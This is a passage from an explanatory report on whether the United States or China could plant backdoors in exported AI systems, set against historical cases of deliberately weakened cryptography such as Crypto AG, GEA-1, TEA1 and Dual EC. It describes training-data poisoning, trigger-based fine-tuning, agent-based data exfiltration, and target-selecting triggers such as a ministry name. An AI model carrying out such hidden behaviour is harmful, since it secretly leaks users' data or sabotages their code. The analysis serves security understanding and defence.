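# Backdoors and planted vulnerabilities in AI systems that the United States or China supplies to foreign users

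## What a planted backdoor in an AI system is and where it could sit

A backdoor in an AI system is a hidden function that its maker adds on purpose to gain access or control the user does not know about. The idea comes from ordinary computing, where a backdoor might be a secret password that opens every copy of a program. In an AI system, a backdoor can also be hidden in the model's weights. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek, consist mostly of these weights, which are billions of numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. Nobody can yet read them the way a programmer reads code.

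Backdoors in AI are an issue between states because the United States and China make nearly all of the leading models. In mid-2026, the National Law Review, an American legal publication, put the two countries' joint share of the computing power for frontier AI at roughly 90 percent. Even national projects that aim at independence often start from an American or Chinese model. K2 Think, from the United Arab Emirates, and Singapore's SEA-LION both build on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The supplier state, meaning the government with legal authority over a developer, could order or persuade that developer to hide something in the systems that foreigners use. Nobody has publicly proved that Washington or Beijing has done this with an AI model. The debate therefore relies on indirect evidence, and the people in it often mean different things by "backdoor".

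### What counts as a backdoor

Most backdoors need a trigger, an input or circumstance that switches them on, such as a rare phrase, a date, or the name of a particular ministry. Until the trigger appears, the system behaves normally, so a tester who doesn't happen to supply it sees nothing wrong. A planted vulnerability is a security flaw that somebody put in on purpose and made to look like an ordinary mistake, such as a login page that skips one check. It needs no trigger, and whoever planted it can plausibly deny doing so, because programmers often leave such flaws by accident. But anyone else who finds the flaw can use it as easily as the agency that planted it.

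Many flaws in AI systems are mistakes, not planted backdoors. In US government tests, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) worked far more often on DeepSeek's R1 model than on comparable American models (Fedasiuk, 2026, *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*). This weakness is serious, but anyone can exploit it, it gives DeepSeek no secret access, and limited safety training would be enough to explain it.

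Political censorship is also different from a backdoor. Beijing openly requires Chinese models to suppress answers that it regards as a threat to social stability, and a user can find most of the forbidden subjects by asking about them. Slanted answers are harder to notice and may matter a great deal to someone who learns history from a chatbot, but they do not give anyone access to the user's machine or files. However, if a developer covertly slanted answers only for certain foreign users, it would have control that they did not know about, which would fit the definition of a backdoor.

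A supplier or its government may also have an off switch, meaning the power to cut users off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, and the customers knew at once that they had lost access and who was responsible. An openly held off switch gives a government leverage and can do real damage, but it becomes a backdoor only when the supplier hides it, for instance as a dormant command in a program that the customer believes to be independent.

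### The hiding places

The earliest place to plant a backdoor is the training data. Data poisoning means adding material to this data so that the model learns a behaviour the poisoner wants. Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to establish a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. Anyone who can get a few hundred pages onto websites that developers copy could therefore try it, even without working for the developer. A Chinese agency could in principle target an American model this way, or an American agency a Chinese one. The developer can search its own data if it knows what to look for. Users can hardly ever do so, because even developers who publish their weights rarely publish their training data (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).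 The backdoor is already in the model when it ships, so the supplier needs no connection to the user.

A developer can plant a backdoor in its own model more directly by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data, in this case examples that pair the trigger with the hidden behaviour. Either method puts the backdoor in the model's weights, where it can make the model give a wrong answer or drop a safety rule, for example, when the trigger appears. The backdoor keeps working without a connection to the supplier, but without that connection the supplier cannot withdraw it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report with the House's China committee that anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products. A backdoor that survived the adaptation could spread to those products without notice.

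Someone who has downloaded a model's weights has white-box access, which means they can inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. A customer who can only send questions and read answers has black-box access. White-box access is plainly better for finding a backdoor, but being able to inspect a model is a long way from understanding it. Fedasiuk writes that such backdoors are extraordinarily difficult, if not impossible, to detect in a conventional review if the security team doesn't know what it is looking for, and that a compromised model can still pass the leading safety benchmarks.

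The files that hold a model's weights can also carry program code, which in some formats runs as soon as someone loads the model. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had flagged over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. A suspicious file need not be malicious, and anyone can upload to Hugging Face, not just the big developers, so Fedasiuk goes too far in treating this as proof that poisoned models are already common. A careful buyer can do more to protect itself at this layer than at any other. The delivery company DoorDash told the House investigators that it accepts only secure file formats and checks model files against cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change if anybody alters the file (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). A matching hash proves that the file is the one the developer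 published, but it cannot show what the developer put in it.

Customers can see almost nothing of the inside of a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's servers and is reached over the internet. The supplier can swap the model or add secret instructions for a single customer and reverse the change within hours, so a clean test one day is weak evidence that the model is safe the next. The supplier is also always connected and receives whatever the customer sends, so it needs no backdoor to read that material. Fedasiuk notes that one request to DeepSeek's V3 through its API (the channel through which other companies' programs call the model) can carry up to 100,000 words of queries, background documents and earlier conversation.

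Client software is the program on the user's own machine that talks to the model, such as a chat app or a coding assistant. It may read files or run commands, so a backdoor in it could do whatever any malicious program does, including copying documents and following commands sent from outside. It would need a network connection to steal data, but it could wipe a disk on a set date without one. Specialists can take client software apart and watch its network traffic, and a hidden marker was found in one such program, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

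An update can add a backdoor to a program that has already passed inspection. The supplier needs a connection only while it delivers the update, and a customer who holds updates back can inspect them before installing. An accident in July 2024 shows how much damage a single update can do. The American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty one that probably caused between $5 billion and $10 billion in damage around the world (Harrell 2025, *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*). Someone who runs downloaded weights has more control over updates than most software users, because a new version of the model is a separate download and the old one keeps working.

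The last place a backdoor could sit is the user's own software. A model that writes code could plant a vulnerability there, and it would remain after the user deleted the model. Code reviewers could see the flaw but might well mistake it for an accident. The supplier needs no connection to the model to exploit it, but someone must be able to reach the finished software over a network and know where the flaw is. This is difficult for a developer that gives its model's weights away, because it usually doesn't know who is running the model or what they have built with it.

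### Why weights alone cannot send data, and what agents change

Weights do nothing by themselves. A separate program, often open-source and chosen by the user, takes in the prompt, does a very long series of multiplications with the weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks one and repeats the process to produce text. None of these steps opens a network connection, and on a machine with no route to the internet even corrupted weights can't leak anything. The common fear that a downloaded Chinese model sends data back to China is therefore mistaken about the weights, though it may be reasonable about DeepSeek's phone app. Big American companies run Chinese models on their own servers to avoid sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission (Lohn (2026),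 in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*).

A model's weights do not send data themselves, but this offers less protection when the model runs as an agent. The user's software then searches the model's output for commands, such as opening a file, fetching a web page or running a script, and carries them out with the user's permissions. A backdoored model that met its trigger could write a command that posts a customer list to an outside server, or request a harmless-looking web address that contains the stolen data.

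How much damage a backdoor can do therefore depends on which tools, files and addresses the user allows. DoorDash says that it treats "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted", which is sensible because it works whether or not anyone finds a backdoor. This protects less against sabotage that uses only permitted actions. For example, a coding agent has to be able to edit code, and its harmful edits look much like good ones.

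### How harm could reach foreigners only

A government that plants a flaw in a popular product endangers its own banks and ministries if they use the product too, so it would want a way to restrict the flaw's effects to chosen targets.

If the supplier hosts the model, the customer account is the easiest way to single out users. The supplier knows who is paying and where the requests come from, and can treat two customers differently without either of them finding out. American agencies have recommended a version of this against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models on a large scale. The agencies advised that providers can route suspected copiers to weaker models without telling them, and can alter the answers once they have confirmed the copying, according to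 Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The advice is good evidence that the technique is practical, but it concerns only suspected or confirmed copiers and is no evidence that ordinary foreign customers get altered answers.

A supplier could also put a backdoor only in a separate export edition. This would work well for client software, which companies already adapt to each market. It would work poorly for published weights, because users in China and abroad download the same file, and anyone could compare two published editions number by number. A developer could prevent that comparison by keeping the clean edition on private servers at home.

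Failing that, the trigger itself can select the target. A model could respond to the language of the prompt, a time zone, or an organisation's name at the top of a document. This is the only one of these methods that works for weights running offline on a machine the supplier doesn't control. It is easier with agents, because they read file paths, email signatures and calendars. Broad cues misfire because, for example, engineers in Shenzhen write prompts in English and many Chinese speakers live in Singapore. The name of one ministry would misfire much less, and a tester would have to guess it. Models can behave differently on such cues. Lohn cites a CrowdStrike report in which a DeepSeek model produced less secure code if the prompt named Tibetans or Uighurs as the customer, though the finding leaves open whether anybody intended the difference.

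### How the two countries supply AI

The leading American models are closed, and foreigners reach them through APIs that the developers, and increasingly the US government, can restrict. Chinese companies mostly publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI has released open weights and DeepSeek sells a hosted service, but these are exceptions to a strong pattern. According to Lohn, the pattern exists because American companies are competing to build the most capable system regardless of cost, while Chinese companies are trying to reach as many users as possible with one that is good enough.

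By late 2026 Chinese models were reaching a large number of users. The best-known figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to models from many companies. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American ones. Those totals seem to cover only the top nine, so Chinese models had at least 53 percent of the traffic and probably more. In a later week one DeepSeek model alone reached 100 trillion tokens, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. DeepSeek designed that model for coding and for agents, the two uses in which a backdoor could do the most harm.

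The gap is smaller when measured by requests. For 5 to 11 October, The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) put the Chinese share of requests at about 48 percent and the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 40.3 percent. OpenRouter's figures also cover only part of the market. They overstate the Chinese share by leaving out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly or buys from an American company's own API, and understate it by leaving out everyone who runs Chinese weights on private machines.

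Downloads are a rough measure of that private use, since automated systems may fetch the same model repeatedly. Alibaba claimed over 3 billion downloads of Qwen by August 2026 and more than 300,000 models derived from it, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the article also cites a South Korean think tank, which counted 1,845 models that accounts in South Korea published on Hugging Face between January and August. Chinese models were the base for 49.3 percent of them, up from 1.2 percent in 2023.

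Backdoors are easier to look for in a Chinese model that users download than in an American model that the supplier hosts. A foreign customer of the hosted model has only black-box access and has to trust the supplier with the data, and the supplier can change the model overnight. Somebody who downloads a Chinese model has white-box access to a fixed copy and can run it offline. If Chinese developers have planted anything in published weights, the evidence remains in thousands of copies abroad, which rival intelligence services can study for years. An American supplier could remove the evidence from a hosted model in an afternoon. This difference doesn't show which government is more likely to plant a backdoor, but it makes a lack of findings weaker evidence of safety for American hosted models than for Chinese open ones.

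In practice, Chinese models reach foreign users through both Chinese and non-Chinese companies. More than 40 companies serve the popular DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, so a customer's data need not go to DeepSeek or to China. But Meinhardt and colleagues describe how Huawei markets DeepSeek through its cloud in South Africa and elsewhere on the continent, and a customer there who uses the model only through that cloud has black-box access and a Chinese host. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on top of Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so its customers use Chinese weights inside an American service. These arrangements may not last. The House committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

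### Three claims to keep apart

An accusation that an AI system has a planted backdoor usually contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a flaw exists, that somebody put it there on purpose, and that a state ordered it.

The existence of a flaw is the easiest thing to establish, because other people can repeat the test. Even so, public warnings often don't show that a flaw exists. The House committees found that the security properties of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren calls this part of their report "a bit handwavy" and objects that the same is true of any AI system. He is right that saying a flaw might exist does not establish that one does.

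Intent is harder to prove, because whoever plants a vulnerability tries to make it look like an accident, and models also learn odd behaviors from their training data that nobody chose. A very specific trigger would be evidence of intent, particularly if it unlocks something useful to the developer. Poisoned examples in the developer's own files, or an engineer's testimony, would be stronger evidence. Outsiders can poison training data too, so proof that somebody planted a backdoor in a Chinese or American model would not by itself show that the developer did it.

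Showing that a state ordered a backdoor requires a document, a witness or an intercepted message. Legal power is not enough, since China's intelligence law and Washington's export orders show that a government can pressure a developer, but not that it asked for a backdoor. Evidence from older technology is also thin. Harrell, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, reviewed a public list of major cyber incidents since 2006 and found none that clearly involved Beijing using a large international Chinese technology company for its hacking, though he adds that many details of these cases remain secret. He also suggests that Beijing may be waiting until Chinese products are too deeply embedded in foreign networks to remove. That is possible, but the lack of known cases is also what one would expect if Beijing had no such plan, so it does not support the theory.

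## Documented cases of weaknesses that states put into exported technology

The historical evidence against Western governments is much stronger. In several cases, leaked documents, official admissions or analysis of the product establish that somebody deliberately weakened a technology before selling it abroad. The best-documented cases all concern encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption suits this kind of sabotage because the customer's messages still arrive and the product seems to work perfectly, even though an agency that intercepts the messages can read them.

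### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. From 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company and rigged its machines so that both agencies could read customers' messages. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) is a Washington Post account of the operation based on an internal CIA history and a parallel German one.

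The relationship began two decades earlier, in the early 1950s, when the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, developed a machine called the CX-52. It briefly stumped American code-breakers, who worried about who would buy it. Miller describes a handshake deal over dinner in Washington in 1951, under which Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved and would get as much as $700,000 for his lost sales. Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons, two specialists who advised the reporters, however, write in Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* that American officials twice rejected the proposal and Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted it. The CIA put the arrangement in writing in 1960 and paid him a lump sum and a yearly fee. At this stage the scheme only kept good machines away from certain countries. The weaker machines that those countries bought were old designs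 with nothing hidden in them.

The move to electronic cipher machines in the 1960s gave the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, a chance to go further. These machines used shift registers, which are rows of cells that each hold a one or a zero. At every step, each bit moves along one place, the last bit drops out, and a new bit, calculated from several chosen cells, fills the first cell. The bits that drop out form a long, random-looking stream, which the machine combines with the message to scramble it.

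The cipher's security depends on which cells the designer chooses. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a clever mathematician could design a circuit whose stream looked endless and random but repeated often enough for the NSA to find the pattern. Repetition makes this kind of cipher breakable because two passages are scrambled with the same bits. Subtracting one scrambled passage from the other cancels the stream and leaves a mixture of the two original messages, which code-breakers can often separate.

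Jenks first tried the idea on the mechanical CX-52. Crypto AG advertised the result as a more secure model, and customers ordered it in large numbers. The NSA then designed the logic of the company's first electronic machine, the H-460. Miller says it went on sale in 1967, while Reuvers and Simons date its release to 1970. They also report that the Italian Army ordered 280, received 82 and returned them all because they didn't work properly. According to Miller, rigging the algorithms sometimes cut code-breaking from months to seconds.

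The company always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. This is the clearest precedent for a separate export edition of an AI product. Reuvers and Simons write that the NSA and CIA also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different ideas of how to use the machines securely. Hagelin also persuaded Brazil to swap theoretically unbreakable machines for ones whose messages the NSA could read.

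By the late 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80, and the CIA feared that he would sell the company or die. The CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG together in June 1970, for $5.75 million according to Miller or about $7 million according to the museum. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved.

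The agencies owned Crypto AG but did not fully control it, because nearly all its employees believed they were making secure machines. NSA officials who visited the factory in August 1970 noticed that its engineers would modify a machine for almost any customer who asked, and any of these changes could have removed the weakness. The agencies therefore brought in designs from outside. The NSA passed its algorithms through a front company to Motorola, which built them into products for Crypto AG, and the Germans worked through advisers from Siemens. A government that wanted a backdoor in an AI model would face the same difficulty. If it told only a handful of people, hundreds of other engineers would keep retraining and testing the model without knowing what they had to preserve.

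At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. During the Iran hostage crisis, the NSA's director could answer President Carter's questions about Iranian reactions about 85 percent of the time, because Iran and Algeria, the go-between, both used Crypto machines. The operation's targets also included American allies in NATO, namely Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. The Soviet Union and China, the two main adversaries, never bought from the company because they suspected its Western ties. Nigeria bought a large shipment, but it had yielded no intelligence two years later, and a company representative found the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

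The secret lasted about 50 years, despite many clues. Documents released in the 1970s showed Hagelin's correspondence with William Friedman, the American cryptologist who had negotiated with him. In 1986 President Reagan described intercepted Libyan messages in a televised address, which made Iran suspicious because it knew Libya used the same machines. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, and the Baltimore Sun published evidence of NSA involvement in 1995. The BND decided the risk was too great and sold its share, and the CIA continued alone from 1994. It sold the company's assets in 2018, according to current and former officials. When Miller's article appeared in 2020, more than a dozen countries were still using Crypto products. Evidently many customers either didn't believe the press reports or found it too costly to switch.

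The evidence is unusually good for a leak. The CIA's historians finished their 96-page account in 2004, and German officials compiled theirs in 2008. Both agencies declined to comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic. A Swiss parliamentary committee later confirmed an important part of the story. According to the committee's summary, translated in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), Swiss foreign intelligence had known about the owners since 1993 and used that knowledge to decrypt foreign communications itself, without telling the responsible minister. The Crypto AG case therefore establishes all three claims in an accusation of this kind: the machines had a flaw, their designers put it there on purpose, and two states ordered it.

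### American export licences

The US government also weakened exports from companies it did not own. Until about 2000, American companies needed its permission to sell strong encryption abroad, so in practice foreigners got weaker encryption with shorter keys.

A key is a string of ones and zeros, and an attacker who knows how a cipher works can try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would take about 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) values of a 64-bit key, 18 minutes to try the roughly 1.1 trillion values of a 40-bit key, and 4 seconds to try the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit key. On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through the search. An agency can also divide the work among machines, and a thousand of them would search all the 64-bit keys in seven months.

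The US government would not allow the export of the 64-bit keys used in the American edition of Lotus Notes, an office program. Ray Ozzie, whose company developed Notes, announced a compromise at a security conference in San Francisco in January 1996, according to *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996). The International Edition would also use 64-bit keys, but it would give 24 bits of each key to the US government.

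The International Edition of Lotus Notes gave the NSA part of each encryption key. It used public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock data with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. The government supplied a public key to Lotus, and the NSA kept the private one. The software locked 24 bits of each 64-bit message key with the NSA's public key and attached them to the message. Other eavesdroppers had to search all 64 bits, but the NSA could unlock the 24 and search only the remaining 40, which made its task about 17 million times easier.

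Lotus disclosed the scheme in its own product text, which Cordian (1998) quoted in an online post asking whether somebody would extract the NSA's key from the software and publish it. Because Lotus disclosed it, the scheme wasn't a backdoor in the strict sense, though customers who never read the technical documentation could easily have missed it. Lotus said it still opposed the export rules, but it preferred giving the NSA an advantage to selling foreigners a 40-bit product that anyone could break. This was arguably better for customers too, provided that they weren't worried about attacks by the NSA and that nobody stole its private key.

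Most companies met the rules in a cruder way. In the early 1990s, Netscape invented SSL, which protects connections between web browsers and websites. *FREAK* (Schneier, 2015) quotes Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, who explains that companies had to weaken their keys deliberately to distribute such software outside the United States. The limit for RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption, was 512 bits. This length is not comparable to the 64 bits above, because an attacker breaks RSA by factoring a large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it, which takes far less work than trying every 512-bit key.

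The United States relaxed the rules, but programmers left the export-grade option in their code so that old software could still connect. In 2015 Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *A Messy State of the Union* how to exploit this option with an attack called FREAK. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website a list of the kinds of encryption it will accept. An attacker who controls the network between them changes this message to ask for export-grade RSA. A website that still supports the old option answers with a 512-bit key. The browser should refuse this key because it didn't ask for one, but many programs had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker then factors the 512-bit key, uses the result to work out the connection's encryption key, and reads everything sent over the connection.

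Dark Reading's *FREAK Out* reported that by then anyone could factor a 512-bit number in under 12 hours with $50 of rented computing power. The NSA's website still accepted the export option. The weakness that the US government had required for foreign users therefore put American internet users at risk too, about 15 years after the requirement lapsed.

Later in 2015, a similar attack called Logjam targeted Diffie–Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over a public channel using a large prime number. Most of the work of breaking it depends only on the prime, and many servers use the same few primes. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, did this work once for the most common 512-bit prime. They could then break individual connections in real time and force export-grade encryption on connections to 80 percent of the servers that still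 supported it.

"Imperfect Forward Secrecy" also estimated that a state could break a 1,024-bit prime, which might let it read connections to 66 percent of the servers that run virtual private networks (VPNs, or encrypted tunnels between offices). No export rule had required anyone to use a prime that short. A spy agency can exploit a weakness it did not create, so a flaw's usefulness to a state is poor evidence that the state planted it.

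### Two European ciphers

The export rules for the American products were public. European standards writers appear to have responded to similar rules by hiding the weakness inside the cipher.

GEA-1 protected mobile data on GPRS, which many phones used before 3G. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an industry body, designed it in 1998 with a 64-bit key. More than 20 years later, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) showed that it offered only 40 bits of security. The cipher combines three shift registers, which it fills from the key. Because of how the filling procedure interacts with the design of two of the registers, those two can start in only 2⁴⁰ combined states. An attacker can try all of these and look up the third register's state in a 44.5-gigabyte table. He needs only 65 bits of the cipher's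 output, which he can work out from predictable parts of a message, such as its header.

Each of the parts looks normal by itself, so the designers might have combined them badly by accident. Beierle and colleagues tested this by generating random registers and checking for the same weakness, and wrote that "in a million tries we never even got close". This is a good way to get evidence about intent, because it estimates how often honest designers would make the same mistake. Shift registers are simple enough to generate at random a million times, but nobody can train a million language models to see how often a particular flaw turns up by chance.

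Export controls probably explain the weakness in GEA-1. French law at the time, for instance, made it much easier to use or import a cipher if an attacker could search its keys in 2⁴⁰ tries, which is exactly the strength of GEA-1. ETSI acknowledged the weakness to the news site Motherboard and attributed it to the export rules, according to XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored*. Beierle and colleagues inferred from the mathematics that the weakness was deliberate, but no public document shows that a particular government asked for it or used it.

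When phones relied on GPRS, most websites had no encryption, so GEA-1 was often the only protection mobile users had. According to CASA's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*, the researchers had to warn phone manufacturers before publication so the manufacturers could remove the cipher, which was still in their current phones.

ETSI also wrote the TETRA standard for two-way radios, which police forces, armies and infrastructure operators use around the world. One of TETRA's several secret encryption algorithms, TEA1, protects data and commands for pipelines, railways and electric grids, as well as some police and military radio. ETSI advertised it as having an 80-bit key, which our imaginary machine would need 38 million years to search. Three researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted the algorithm from a Motorola radio and found that it used only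 32 bits. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) gives the full analysis.

A few lines of code weaken TEA1. Before the cipher encrypts anything, they mix the ten bytes of the key into a four-byte number. The encryption then depends only on that number, so an attacker can search for it and ignore the real key. Zetter reports in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that this took the researchers less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. Crypto Museum describes a demonstration on a laptop from 1998, which suggests that a patient amateur could have broken the cipher almost from the beginning.

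Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) explains that TETRA does not authenticate individual transmissions, so an attacker who has got a radio onto a network can send false ones as well as eavesdrop. On a network that controls a railway or a power grid, false transmissions could cause physical damage.

ETSI denies that TEA1 has a backdoor. It told Motherboard that it had specified the TETRA standards "together with national security agencies" and that export rules determined the strength of the encryption. It also said that it knew of no attack on a working network. Wouter Bokslag of Midnight Blue replied that deliberately weakening a product without telling the public "seems like the definition of a backdoor".

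*Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, by researchers outside this dispute, calls the term "backdoor" debatable because the weakness is obvious to anyone who sees the algorithm. But the paper also points out that ETSI could have met the export rules with an openly declared 32-bit key.

ETSI's denial fails because the export rules explain why the key was short, but not why ETSI told customers that it was long.

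At least one government knew by 2006 that the encryption was weak. Hackaday cites a leaked American diplomatic cable from that year, about Italian plans to sell TETRA radios to Iran, which describes the encryption as "less than 40-bits". Customers did not learn this until July 2023, when Midnight Blue published its findings. What is known about the security agencies' role comes partly from admissions and partly from leaks, but nobody has published evidence of which agency asked for the key reduction, or whether any agency exploited it. The researchers could confirm the key reduction because they could read the code that performed it, whereas a model's weights cannot be read in this way.

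### Dual_EC_DRBG and the Juniper firewalls

A cipher with a long key is still useless if an eavesdropper can guess the key. Computers make keys with a random-number generator, a program that calculates a long series of unpredictable numbers from a secret starting number. Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) was a generator that the NSA promoted and the American standards agency NIST published in 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace its history in *Dual EC*.

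Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, a set of pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. There is a rule for adding two points to get a third, and multiplying a point by 5 means adding five copies of it together. Computers can multiply a point by an enormous number quickly. Going backwards is practically impossible: someone who sees only the original point and the result cannot work out the number. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number s. In each round it does the following:

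1. It multiplies P by s. The x-coordinate of the result becomes the new secret number, t.
2. It multiplies Q by t. It takes the x-coordinate of this point, drops 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the other 240.
3. It starts again at step 1, with t in place of s.

Suppose that whoever chose the points began with Q, picked a secret number d, and set P = dQ. To everyone else, P and Q look like two unrelated points. An attacker who knows d sees 240 bits of output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, which takes a computer very little time. One of these gives the point tQ. Multiplying it by d gives d × tQ = t × dQ = tP. The generator calculates tP in step 1 of the next round, and the x-coordinate of tP is its next secret number. With a little more output, the attacker can tell which of the guesses was right and then calculate everything that the generator will produce, including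 the keys.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly pointed out this possibility in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew d, and nobody outside the NSA has shown it since. The case against the agency became much stronger in 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that linked it to a deliberate weakness in the standard. NIST withdrew its support for the generator after the leaks. The NSA also reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in one of its products. RSA has denied that it knowingly weakened anything. It is mathematically certain that a backdoor was possible, the NSA's intention is known from leaks, and its possession of d is a well-supported inference.

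The attack was harder in practice than in theory. In the 2006 version of the standard, a program could mix fresh input into the generator between requests, which hindered the attack. A change to the standard in March 2007 removed this obstacle, as Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* explains. The project's researchers also found that products from RSA and Microsoft and the free library OpenSSL differed a good deal in how easily an attacker could exploit them, partly because of accidental bugs.

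The American company Juniper used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls, which guard company networks and run VPNs. It had replaced the standard's Q with its own point, and said in 2013 that a second generator processed the output so that the raw output was never exposed. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its products. Some of this code let an intruder log in as an administrator, and the rest made it possible to decrypt VPN traffic. Outside researchers compared the old and new software and found that the intruder had made decryption possible by changing a few constants. Matthew Green's *On Juniper backdoor* (Cryptography Engineering, 2015) dates the change to 2012.

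The intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another point, presumably one for which he knew d. Juniper's code already contained the rest of the backdoor, so he needed to change nothing else. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016) found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that a coding error had kept the second generator, Juniper's safeguard, from ever running. That error and several other changes that helped an attacker came in the same 2008 release that introduced Dual EC. One of the changes lengthened a random number that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of each VPN connection, so that it revealed enough output for the attack. The researchers put their own Q into a firewall and decrypted its VPN traffic just by listening.

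Juniper has admitted the 2012 intrusion but declined to explain it further. Whether anyone arranged the 2008 changes on purpose can still only be inferred. Together they are suspicious, but each has an innocent explanation, and no published document shows that the NSA or anyone else asked for them. The intruder's change was certainly deliberate, but the code alone is not enough to establish whether the intruder worked for a state.

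American officials use the term "nobody but us" for weaknesses that only their own agencies can exploit. Dual EC seemed an ideal example because the attack is infeasible without the secret value d, but an outsider took control of the weakness in Juniper's firewalls for about three years. The firewalls' users, many of them American, had no way to notice. A secret trigger in an AI model would carry a similar risk. Someone who broke into the developer's systems could retrain the model to respond to a trigger of their own, and the developer might be reluctant to investigate behaviour that it had agreed to hide.

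### What the record leaves out

All of these cases come from the United States and Europe, and none involves a Chinese supplier. This is partly because of how they came to light. Somebody leaked the CIA's history to reporters who were free to print it, a Swiss parliamentary committee investigated its own country's intelligence service, and university researchers published attacks on ciphers whose weaknesses their own governments may have wanted. China has no independent press or parliament to expose such a case, so a Chinese operation like Crypto AG would be much less likely to be revealed from inside the country. Foreign researchers can still take Chinese products apart, the way Midnight Blue took apart a Motorola radio, so the difference is smaller for evidence found in products than for evidence found in documents.

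The accusations about Huawei's network equipment and China's accusations about Nvidia's chips remain unproven. Harrell's review of known cyber incidents found no clear case of Beijing working through a large Chinese technology company. This is only limited evidence in China's favour, because a similar review in 2019 would have missed Crypto AG, which the CIA had owned for almost 50 years. The documented cases show that Western governments have been willing to weaken exports, including exports to their allies, but not whether China has done so less often.

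Failed schemes are also mostly missing from the record, which makes planting weaknesses look more reliable than it is. A few are known only because they involved Crypto AG. The CIA tried to buy the company for $2 million in 1959, but the plan fell through after accountants valued it at less. French intelligence tried to buy it in 1967, and the Americans later insisted on shutting France out. Other suppliers probably refused to cooperate, and engineers probably repaired other weaknesses without knowing they were deliberate.

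The documented cases leave out any schemes that nobody has discovered. Crypto AG's ownership stayed secret for 50 years, and GEA-1's weakness for more than 20. Chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years. If a government had planted a backdoor in one of them at the start, and it stayed secret as long as these did, the public would learn of it in the 2040s at the earliest.

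## Accusations against exported equipment that remain unproven

Most accusations that exported equipment contains a backdoor are not supported by a leaked agency history or mathematical evidence. A government or a newspaper makes the allegation, the supplier denies it, and engineers take the product apart if they can get one. Several such disputes since 2012 have made it fairly clear what the product could do, but there is no agreement about why it had those capabilities.

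### Huawei and the British inspectors

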